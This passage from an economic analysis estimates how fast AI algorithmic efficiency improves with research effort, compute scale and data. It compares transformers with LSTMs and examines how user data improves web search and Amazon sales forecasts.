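For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates, which are all natural logarithms of the yearly gain. Half the weight goes to 1.17, the part of the fall in inference prices that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to algorithmic efficiency on the GPQA Diamond science questions. The other three get a sixth each:

- 0.99, from the 2024 paper on language models by Ho and others.
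- 0.92, from a study of image recognition in which the required computation halved every nine months.
- 0.09, for the part of progress in language models that doesn't depend on the scale of training.

The weighted average is 0.92, or a 2.5-fold gain a year.

For research effort, Tadepalli uses the growth of staff at leading AI companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85, and the figure for AI companies together was about 0.88. Tadepalli settles on 0.86, or 2.4-fold a year. The result is

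r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year, while research effort doubled about 1.24 times. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges and recalculated the ratio of the two rates for each one, which gave an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The four weights are a matter of judgement, and changing an input can change the result substantially. Gundlach and colleagues' yearly factor falls from 3.2 to 0.85 when every open-weight model is included. Using 0.85 in Tadepalli's average would lower the growth rate of efficiency to 0.25 and r to 0.29.

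In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation with rounder numbers. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r exactly 1. Their agreement with Tadepalli only weakly supports either estimate, because both take efficiency from the 2024 paper and base research effort on similar headcounts.

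### Why 52% is not comparable with a factory's 20%

With an r of 1.07, doubling cumulative research multiplies the required computation by 2^(−1.07), or 0.48, a fall of 52%. The fall per doubling was 20% for Wright's aircraft and for memory chips. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show that AI developers learn more than twice as fast as factories.

A factory gains experience by making goods that it sells, so the experience costs it little extra, but an AI developer has to pay for research separately. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion on research so far and is about to spend $1 billion on computation to train a model. If it first spends another $1 billion on research, doubling its cumulative total, the same model will need only $480 million of computation. That saves $520 million per model, so the extra research is worth the money only if the company trains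 at least two such models or values the research for some other reason.

The learning rates also depend on how fast each measure of experience grows. At Tadepalli's growth rate, cumulative research doubles about every ten months, whereas Google's cumulative tokens, by the earlier estimate, doubled almost four times in the year to May 2026. If experience were measured by those tokens, the same 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency would give a learning rate of only 21%.

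Bloom and others estimated an r of about 0.32 for research in the whole American economy, according to the Epoch AI summary of the chess study. Wright's b for aircraft was also 0.32, so both imply a learning rate of 20%. The match is a coincidence, because r describes how the country's productivity responded to research and b describes how the cost of a plane responded to the number built.

Computation is also only part of the cost of a model, whereas Wright's curve describes the cost of a finished plane. A 52% fall in the computation needed for a training run does not change the salaries of the people who prepare the run, and chip prices can rise or fall separately.

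### Research effort and the passage of time

Like the ratio that Sahal found behind experience curves in manufacturing, the formula r = g_A/g_R doesn't show what caused the improvement. Even if better tools, ideas from other sciences or larger training runs caused the 2.5-fold yearly improvement in efficiency, dividing 0.92 by 0.86 would still give 1.07.

Progress can also lead companies to do more research. AI companies hired rapidly after ChatGPT showed what language models could do, and Cunningham and colleagues note that their budgets depend largely on what investors expect. Suppose efficiency had grown at 0.92 for reasons unrelated to these companies' staff, and that companies had responded to each 1% gain by expanding their staff by about 0.93%. Staff would have grown at 0.86 and the measured r would be 1.07, even though the additional researchers had contributed nothing. Reverse causation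 is very unlikely to explain the whole relationship, but the ratio alone isn't enough to rule that out.

A change in the growth of research effort would be more informative. If AI companies stopped expanding their research staff but kept everyone they have, efficiency should improve about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third, assuming λ is 1 and r is 1.07. The gains shrink because each year's research adds a smaller fraction to the accumulated total. A pure time trend would predict a 2.5-fold improvement every year. The industry has had no such pause to test this, nor anything like the wartime orders that helped economists study aircraft production.

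The growth rates in Tadepalli's ratio cover different periods, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The headcounts begin in late 2022. Three of the four efficiency estimates cover about a decade from 2012, and the fourth, which has the most weight, covers April 2024 to November 2025.

Using the growth of research staff in place of the growth of cumulative research could distort the result considerably, because cumulative research responds slowly when hiring speeds up. Suppose research staff had grown by 22% a year for a long time, then began growing 2.4-fold a year. After three years the staff would be about 13 times as large, but cumulative research would have grown less than 4-fold, because so much of it came from the earlier period. Cumulative research would have grown at an average rate of 0.45 a year, compared with 0.86 for staff, and the same gain in efficiency would imply an r of about 2.

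### Counting the researchers

Paper counts and headcounts are poor measures of research effort. Companies publish only some of their findings, so a count of papers misses much of the work that goes into commercial models. A headcount includes employees who do no research and gives a new graduate the same weight as the company's best scientist.

Neither measure has to be complete to give the right r. If a count of papers always captured a tenth of the relevant research, it would still grow at the correct rate. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimate goes wrong when the missing research grows faster or slower than the research the measure includes.

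Leaving out relevant research is a serious problem here because ideas move easily between fields. The transformer relies on residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that researchers developed for image recognition. A count of papers on language leaves out that work, but a count of all AI papers would include many that have nothing to do with language models. OpenAI's headcount also leaves out the university researchers whose papers its staff read.

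According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23% a year. The table shows r for this figure, for Tadepalli's figure for leading companies, and for a figure from Ho and Whitfill that also includes computing used for experiments. The rows give three possible rates of efficiency improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Sector staff (1.23-fold a year) | Staff at leading companies (2.4-fold) | Company staff and experiments (3.2-fold) |
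|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 11.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

An r of 11 would mean that doubling cumulative research makes models about 2,000 times as efficient, which is implausible. The correct measure probably lies between the first two columns, since a developer benefits from outside research but gets more from its own. If the two kinds of research mattered equally and grew at 0.21 and 0.86, their combined growth would start at about 0.53. With efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year, r would then be 1.7.

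Data creates a mismatch in the other direction. If better training data accounts for much of the gain in efficiency, the measure of research effort should include what developers spend on data. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that Surge AI, a data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue. A headcount of AI researchers omits this spending. If data spending has grown faster than the number of researchers, the estimates of r are too high.

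Headcounts are also becoming a less useful measure of research effort as AI systems do more of the research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That work contributes to algorithmic efficiency, but headcounts don't include it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring growth in research effort by adding up the growth rates of its inputs (researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI assistants), each weighted by its share of research spending. They reason that a company that spends its budget well will put more money into the inputs that contribute more. If a company spent 40% of its research budget on staff, 50% on experiments and 10% on AI assistants, and these inputs grew at rates of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, research effort would grow at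 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3, or 1.0. AI companies haven't published the spending figures the method needs, and have published almost nothing on what they spend on AI assistants.

### Research with diminishing returns

The power law that follows from Jones's equation looks like an experience curve, but it describes ordinary research with diminishing returns. The equation contains no term for production, so it predicts the same gain in efficiency whether a developer sells twice as many tokens next year or none at all, as long as its research effort stays the same.

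The historical record fits this reading. Most of the progress that Ho and others measured in their 2024 paper came before language models had a mass market, since their data start in 2012 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers can improve without selling it. In both cases, efficiency rose substantially with hardly any commercial production to learn from.

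AI researchers learn by training models, much as manufacturers learn by making goods, but they train most of those models as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to runs that didn't directly produce a public model. A manufacturer would classify such experimental work as research and development.

Sales can still speed up research indirectly, as in the chemical industry, because companies and investors fund research out of current revenue or in the hope of more. A forecaster of algorithmic efficiency should therefore look first at research budgets, and use sales mainly to predict future budgets.

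## From LSTM to transformer: gains that came with more compute

Part of the measured rise in algorithmic efficiency may come from scale, although researchers usually attribute the rise to better knowledge. Some methods save proportionally more computation as training runs get bigger. Experiments on small models suggest that two such methods account for most of the measured gain in language models over the past decade, but that conclusion extrapolates far beyond the scale tested. Computing power is also a major input to AI research. A curve of efficiency against cumulative compute therefore combines the effects of scale, research and experience, and nobody has yet separated them.

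### Two architectures

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information about what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can access every earlier token directly and weigh how much each one matters for predicting the next. During training, it can also process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

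Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how quickly each design improves with more computation. (Gundlach also led the study of inference prices.) They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned each design separately. They then fitted

error = 1.9 + A·C^(−α)

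where C is the number of operations used in training, 1.9 is the error that no model can get below on this text, and α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. That looks like a small difference, but halving the error above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much computation with the transformer and about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM. (Exponents vary with the text and the way it is split into tokens, so these aren't comparable with the ones in the first section.)

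The transformer's advantage grows with scale. According to Epoch AI, an LSTM needs 6.3 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3×10^16. A revised version of the paper raises the first figure to 7.9. The second figure is an extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8×10^17 operations to match that transformer, and Epoch AI puts the largest LSTM runs below 10^17.

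### What the other innovations added

Researchers have changed most parts of the transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tested several of these changes by putting older components back into a small modern transformer, one at a time. The most valuable change to the architecture, rescaling the numbers inside the network before each processing step instead of after it, made training 1.87 times as efficient. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, made it 1.17 times as efficient. Different schedules for adjusting the parameters made a difference of less than 5%.

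Multiplying the individual gains suggests that a modern transformer would be about 3.5 times as efficient as a 2017-style one. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, the factor was only 1.33. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern model than it did in its original setting. Combining the published gains for separate techniques will therefore overestimate progress. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the later changes should not become much more valuable at larger scale.

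The other change that depended strongly on scale was a correction to how developers divide computation between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and others at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any increase in computation into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the older advice wastes almost no computation at 10^19 operations, but at 2×10^23 it takes about nine times as much computation as following the newer advice.

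Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 study. Its correction is one of the better candidates for learning from experience, because the error became expensive only when developers trained much larger models. But DeepMind's researchers found the correction through dedicated experiments, which in a factory would count as research rather than learning-by-doing.

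### The extrapolation to frontier scale

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 2×10^23 operations, their estimate of the compute used in frontier training in 2025. At that scale, they put the total gain over an LSTM at 21,400-fold. The switch to transformers contributed 846-fold and the Chinchilla correction nearly 10-fold. Everything else contributed only about 2.6-fold, and most of that came from mixture-of-experts designs, for which they assumed a factor of two taken from other studies. The transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, make up 91% of the total in logarithmic terms.

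Even the mixture-of-experts gain may depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain keeps rising with more computation.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. The 2024 paper by Ho and others implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same years. The remaining factor of about three could come from better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

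### Why a steeper curve looks like steady progress

The LSTM and the transformer each appear as a downward-sloping straight line on a graph of error above the floor against computation, with both axes logarithmic. The transformer's line is steeper, so the horizontal gap between the two, which is the transformer's efficiency gain, widens as computation increases. If developers raise training computation by the same percentage every year, the gap widens by the same distance each year, which on a logarithmic axis means that the efficiency gain grows by a constant percentage. An analyst who compares each year's transformer with an LSTM will therefore record steady yearly progress, even if nobody has improved the transformer since the first year.

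Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute for training frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year. At that pace, a series of ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design would appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the series would show no progress, because its efficiency advantage would stay at a factor of two.

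Forethought uses the same results to estimate that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have improved 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even the 13-month doubling time is misleading as a rate, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch to transformers.

The effects of scale and experience were hard to separate in American coal plants because generating units got larger as experience accumulated. AI has the same problem, since research effort and the size of training runs have grown together for over a decade. A plot of efficiency against cumulative research would look smooth even if larger runs had produced most of the gain.

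Bigger training runs with LSTMs would not have produced the transformer's gains, so someone first had to invent the transformer. Similarly, an assembly line takes ingenuity to design but saves money only at high volume. The transformer's gains required both the new architecture and the scale, so any estimate of how much each contributed depends on which one is held fixed.

The choice greatly affects estimates of the returns to research. If Tadepalli had used only the 0.09 for progress that doesn't depend on the scale of training, r would have been about 0.1, a tenth of the main estimate.

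### How far the evidence reaches

The largest runs in these experiments used about 10^18 operations for transformers and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the conclusions about 10^23 extrapolate over at least five orders of magnitude. The revised paper's central estimate for 2023 is 3,360-fold, about half the earlier figure. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the error at 10^16 operations held at its measured value. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress under each of these assumptions.

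LSTMs may also have more potential than the comparison shows, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. One recommended setting for LSTMs switches off random parts of the network during training. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing it at this scale reduced the error from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. But a 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale, so the basic result doesn't depend on one set of experiments.

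A more serious gap is that Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data quality. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such experiments. The researchers took a public model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With the most compute, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

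The reported joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold that comes from multiplying the two gains. Still, data contributed more than all the design changes together, without any increase in scale. The researchers suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text along with good. If so, the gain from data also depends on scale, but it shrinks as training grows.

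The 30-fold speedup in the nanoGPT speedrun also makes it hard to believe that small models have gained almost nothing from new methods. However, training time can fall when software uses the chips better, even if the number of operations stays the same.

Post-training is also missing. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks this probably works better at larger scale, since a model must solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured the effect cleanly. Epoch AI also noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only as training runs grow can't explain that improvement, and Epoch AI considers better data the more likely cause.

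### Compute as an input to research

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that innovations often look good in small tests but disappoint in large ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that is right, a lab with many talented researchers but few chips would miss the most valuable ideas.

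Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated

log(K/H) = constant + σ·log(w/p)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of computation. The coefficient σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation, a laboratory will use σ percent more compute per employee. A value above 1 means that the two inputs replace each other fairly easily, and a value near 0 means that each is of little use without more of the other.

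This equation gave a σ of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of such experiments a laboratory can run depends on its research compute divided by its training compute, so the second equation also includes training compute. It gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate implies that a laboratory could make up for scarce compute by hiring, while the second implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

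The two versions give different results because they price the same purchases differently. The price of each operation fell steeply relative to wages while laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute, which by that measure implies they were substituting compute for something else. But the largest training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, so an experiment near the frontier became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls 10-fold while the largest run grows 1,000-fold, an experiment at 1% of the frontier's size costs 100 times as much as before. If compute is priced by the cost of such an experiment, laboratories spent a growing share on it even as it got more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

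The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second version depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, and this assumption holds that number constant. The ratio may also be far too low, since by the estimate in the previous section, experiments took up most of OpenAI's research computing that year.

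Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a historical argument against the second version. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. Progress should have slowed if it depended on those experiments, but it didn't. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments at a given capability level on the same chips. The historical argument is weaker if larger training runs produced much of the measured progress, because growing budgets could then have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

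### The two-thirds share

A simpler approach is to look at how a laboratory divides its research budget. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) start from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. The share rises to about 75% if they count only research staff and include stock granted to employees and a broader range of research spending, and they settle on two thirds.

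As in the method that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, an input's share of spending indicates how much it contributes, provided that markets are competitive. With a share of two thirds for compute, research effort is proportional to

K^(2/3)·L^(1/3)

where L is research labour. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, but doubling only the number of researchers raises it by 26%. The return to researchers alone is therefore r/3.

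For language models, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 drops to 0.63. By this formula, a laboratory with twice the researchers and twice the experiment compute throughout its history would need 73% less computation for the same performance. Doubling only the researchers would reduce the computation needed by 35%. Measuring experience by headcount therefore attributes much of the contribution of compute to researchers, and a learning curve based on it will mislead forecasters if staff and compute stop growing together.

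The two-thirds figure comes from one company in one year, and Nvidia's dominance makes the chip market far from competitive. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If the true value is well below 1, the return to adding researchers shrinks towards zero as compute becomes the bottleneck.

### A curve against cumulative compute

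Cumulative compute is an appealing measure of experience because it combines training runs and experiments in one number that analysts can estimate from the outside. If efficiency rises 2.23-fold a year, as the 6,930-fold gain implies, and compute rises 4.2-fold, the curve would have a learning rate of 32%. Forecasters could use that rate as long as compute budgets keep growing at the same pace.

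A curve plotted against cumulative compute would provide very little evidence about learning. When compute grows fivefold a year, the cumulative total is always 1.25 times the latest year's amount, so a curve against experience has exactly the same shape as a curve against current scale. Economists could separate the effects of experience and scale for Ford's armoured car because cumulative output kept rising after monthly output had fallen, but frontier training has had no comparable cutback.

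The two readings have very different implications for how a developer should use its chips. A thousand training runs of 10^20 operations add as much to cumulative compute as a single run of 10^23. If accumulated experience lowers costs, a developer should learn at least as much from the thousand small runs as from the large one. If the gain depends on the size of the run, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stay where it was at 10^20 operations, even after all thousand small runs. If most of the compute goes into experiments, the curve mainly measures spending on research.

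To separate these effects, a developer could train models at several sizes with each year's best methods. Year-to-year improvement at a fixed size would reflect new knowledge, and any difference in that improvement between sizes would reflect scale. The experiments on LSTMs and on training data did this with very small models. Only a few companies could afford to repeat it near the frontier, and they would still need separate records of their research and production runs to learn where the new knowledge came from.

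## Search engines and sales forecasts: what more user data bought

Products that improve with user data allow a cleaner test of learning from use than frontier training does, because a researcher can delete some of the data and leave the algorithm unchanged. Much of the evidence comes from web search and Amazon's sales forecasts. More data improved search results, especially for rare searches, but each doubling of the data brought only a small gain, and better results seem to attract few additional users. Amazon's forecasts improved as a product's sales history got longer, but not as the number of products grew.

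### The data flywheel

A data flywheel is a loop in which use yields data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. When more people drive with Google Maps, for instance, its traffic predictions get better, which attracts more drivers. A factory with an experience curve has a similar loop, since lower costs allow lower prices and therefore more sales. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, modelled competition between firms that learn from customer data. In their 2020 working paper on the same model, they describe three differences from learning-by-doing:

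- Data raises what customers will pay, whereas factory experience lowers the cost of a unit. In the model, the leading firm charges more as it learns, while a factory in the same position would charge less. A plot of cost against volume would miss this kind of improvement, so researchers have to measure quality.
- A firm can learn about one customer at a time. Google's Nest thermostat learns the temperatures that one household prefers, which Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. Google Maps relies on across-user learning, because data from each driver improves the predictions for all of them.
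- The product can improve while customers are using it. An airline's existing planes don't get better when the factory learns something from the next one, but a traffic app does.

Within-user learning makes customers reluctant to leave, because a rival would have to learn their preferences from scratch, but it doesn't help a firm win new customers. Other things being equal, it is also less profitable for the leading firm than across-user learning, because customers who expect to become dependent demand a lower price at the start.

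A product that learns both from its users as a whole and from each user's own history gives people a reason to choose whatever they expect others to choose. Each user builds up a personal history that is hard to give up, so it makes sense to start with the product that will get the most data from everyone else. Hagiu and Wright think Google search probably benefits from this, even though people can easily try Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

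### How the shape of the learning curve decides who wins

In the basic version of the model, two firms with equal costs compete for the same customers in every period. A firm's product is worth s + f(N) to each customer, where s is its value without any data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already made sales, and f is its learning function. Whichever firm wins the customers also gets their data. Either firm may sell at a loss today to get data that will be valuable later. The winner is the firm with the higher value of

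s + (1 − δ)·[f(N) + δ·f(N+1) + δ²·f(N+2) + …]

where δ is what a dollar in the next period is worth today. The expression is a weighted average of the product's value in all periods, assuming that the firm wins every one of them.

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 and data can add at most $10 per period to the product's value. The incumbent has reached that maximum, and the entrant has no data. If the entrant can reach it in two periods, gaining $5 in each, its data has an average discounted value of $8.55. It will win if its product without data is worth at least $1.45 more than the incumbent's. If learning takes ten periods at $1 each, the average drops to $5.86 and the entrant needs an advantage of $4.14. The incumbent's lead is much harder to overcome when learning is slow and steady, even though the data eventually adds the same value in both cases.

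An entrant with a better algorithm can win without any data. If it got $2 of value from each of the ten periods, the average would be $11.72, more than the incumbent's $10. But at first it would have to sell at $10 or more below cost, because customers compare the two products as they are today. This is difficult for a free product. If prices are stuck at zero and learning is across users, customers choose whichever product is currently better, and the entrant's faster learning doesn't help it.

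The learning function measures value to customers, which can differ greatly from technical accuracy. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright give the example of systems that warn drivers of collisions. A moderate amount of driving data might make such a system 90% accurate, but reaching 99.99% takes far more. Most of the value may come from that last improvement, which covers rare events such as dust storms. Handling unusual cases adds much less value to a film recommendation service.

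### Four times the data for half the error

*Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, notes that a well-designed search engine, like most statistical systems, has an error proportional to n^(−1/2), where n is the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as much data. If an engine makes errors in 8% of cases with 10,000 records, it needs 40,000 records to reach 4% and 160,000 to reach 2%. The first step removes four percentage points with 30,000 extra records, and the second removes two points with 120,000, so each extra record in the second step reduces the error by an eighth as much on average.

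This formula is also an experience curve, with b equal to 0.5. Its learning rate is 29%, higher than the 20% for aircraft. A learning rate can therefore be high even when returns to each additional record diminish rapidly.

A leader that always has four times as much data as its rival will have half the error rate, but the gap between their error rates shrinks as both collect more data. In this example, the gap is 4 percentage points when the rival has 10,000 records and 1 point when it has 160,000. People using a search engine might hardly notice a 1-point gap, but it would matter a great deal to passengers in self-driving cars.

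### Past searches and the quality of results

Search engines record which results people click and use this data to rank results for later searches. Researchers often judge search quality by the click-through rate, which is how often a search leads to a click. A study by He et al., most of whom worked at Microsoft, used browser logs of more than 500 billion searches on two large engines. Queries with many past clicks had click-through rates about 20 percentage points higher than queries with few.

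Most of that difference probably doesn't come from learning, because popular queries tend to be easier to answer. To control for this, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 queries that started out rare and became moderately popular within a year. Click-through rates for these queries rose by only about 2 points over the first 1,000 clicks. New web pages don't explain the rise, since about 98% of clicks went to pages that weren't new to the engine.

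A gain of even 2 percentage points may matter to competition. Both engines had click-through rates of around 70% on rare queries. If a new engine could reach 60% without any user data, a gain of 2 to 3 points would close 20% to 30% of its gap with established engines.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, made a similar estimate using Bing's internal logs. They followed 43,991 search terms that Bing had not recorded in the previous year. The main difficulty was that the people searching for a term change over time. When a news story breaks, for example, early searchers may be more eager to click than later ones. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes in clicks that they could attribute to Bing putting a different result at the top.

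By their estimate, going from 300 past searches for a term to 1,900 raises the click-through rate on the top result by 1.5 percentage points, and going from 1 to 5,000 raises it by 6.1. Both are roughly half a point per doubling. If every search without a click on the top result counted as a failure, the failure rate would fall by less than 1% per doubling, compared with 20% for the cost of Wright's aircraft. That comparison understates Bing's improvement, because many people wouldn't click the top result however good it was.

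Allcott and colleagues also estimated that access to Google's data on queries and clicks would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate speculative, partly because it applies a curve fitted to new queries to much more popular ones.

### Rare searches

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* In April 2020 they worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, which produced results for 5,000 queries using amounts of its user data ranging from 0.1% to 100%. Cliqz kept its algorithm and index of web pages the same. For about 500 of the queries, assessors rated the results without knowing which engine or how much data had produced them.

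For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse and were still improving when it used all of its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Since rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, they explain most of the overall difference in quality between Cliqz and Google.

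Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because an engine with less data would also have a worse-trained algorithm. But their method of reducing the data probably exaggerates the effect on rare queries. They multiplied each click count by the chosen percentage and rounded down, so a page with a single recorded click lost it even when they kept 90% of the data. If Cliqz had had 10% fewer users, about nine in ten of those single clicks would have remained.

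The importance of rare queries also depends on the search engine. In the Cliqz data, a rare query was one made about once a week. On Bing, Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7% of searches were for queries made fewer than 100 times in a year. They estimated that more data would significantly help perhaps half of all queries but only 15% of searches. A query that is rare on a small engine may be common on Google, so the share of searches that lack data should shrink as an engine grows.

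Search engines can also learn about one query from another. He and colleagues give the example of "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", which both engines answered well the first time anyone seems to have entered it, because they had data on similar searches. They also grouped 1.1 billion distinct queries by the pages people clicked and found only about 118 million different intentions. More data reveals more of these connections. Counting only past searches for an exact phrase therefore understates a search engine's relevant experience, much as counting only a chip maker's own output understates its experience if it also learns from rivals.

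In another experiment, a smaller search engine in China tested the value of a rival's data. It normally used the market leader's autocomplete service to help generate its search suggestions. The company randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to keep or lose this help over 108 days (Sen 2024). Klein and colleagues report that losing it reduced clicks on suggestions by 4.6%. The experiment shows the effect under commercial conditions, but the leader's service combines its data with its own algorithm, so the 4.6% doesn't measure the value of data alone.

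### From better results to more users

A flywheel also requires users to respond to better quality. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom mostly used Google for search. They offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. A browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for a random group of those who accepted.

The users noticed and gave Bing lower ratings, but most did not act on it. Reversing the results reduced Bing's market share in this group by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. The true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points. The effect could also be larger over several years if a search engine's reputation changes slowly.

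Allcott and colleagues combined this estimate with their curve for Bing's data in a model of the American desktop market. Giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's share at 88.9%. In simulations of other changes to the market, the data flywheel added only about 1% to the direct effect, so a policy that directly shifted 10 percentage points of market share would shift about 10.1 in total. The flywheel's effect remained small even when they assumed the strongest response to quality that their data allowed.

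Google's large share seems to come much more from being the default search engine and from people's lack of experience with Bing. A third of the Google users who took the $10 chose to keep Bing after the payments ended. In the model, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone were attentive, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were.

### Amazon's sales forecasts

In a 2019 study of Amazon's sales forecasts, Patrick Bajari and others separated the effect of having data on more products from the effect of having a longer sales history for each one. *Data Network Effects* (Schaefer and Sapi, 2019) reports that the forecasts for a product improved as Amazon observed it for longer, with diminishing returns, but that adding more products in the same category had no noticeable effect.

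If forecast errors fell as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of weeks of sales data, a product with four years of history would have half the error of a product with one year. Amazon would need another twelve years of data to halve the error again.

The result for additional products is evidence against a strong flywheel, because data on one toaster apparently did little to improve forecasts for another. The length of history doesn't favour large retailers much either, because a small shop that stocks the same toaster also gains one week of data every week, though each week contains fewer sales and is therefore less informative about demand.

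A product's sales history also grows exactly as fast as the product ages. Demand may become steadier and easier to predict as a product matures, regardless of what the retailer has learned. Economists have the same problem separating the effects of experience and time in manufacturing.

### Can a large firm keep its lead?

Google argues that the benefits of more data diminish quickly, which would let a much smaller competitor catch up. The Amazon results and the popular queries on Cliqz support this view. Schaefer and Sapi also cite a 2017 study by Chiou and Tucker that found no sign that search results got worse when engines kept data on individual users for less time.

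If old data adds little, cumulative searches are a poor measure of experience. An engine whose quality depends on last month's searches benefits from its current size, which is an economy of scale. It would lose that benefit soon after its users left, whereas permanent improvements from experience would remain.

Those who expect large firms to keep their advantage point out that data on users can make other data more valuable. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found that Yahoo's results for a keyword improved faster with additional searches when Yahoo knew more about the people searching. Their data covered about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in 2010. A large firm may therefore be further along its learning curve and also have a steeper one. An experiment that removes clicks from a single engine, as at Cliqz, would miss part of this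 advantage because it doesn't change how much the engine can learn from each click.

Klein and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by Prüfer and Schottmüller. If user data makes innovation cheaper, a dominant firm can quickly copy any improvement a smaller rival makes. Investors who foresee this won't fund the rival, and the dominant firm then has less reason to innovate. Prüfer and Schottmüller would therefore require dominant firms to share data when this effect is strong enough. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already gives rival search engines a right to request such data.

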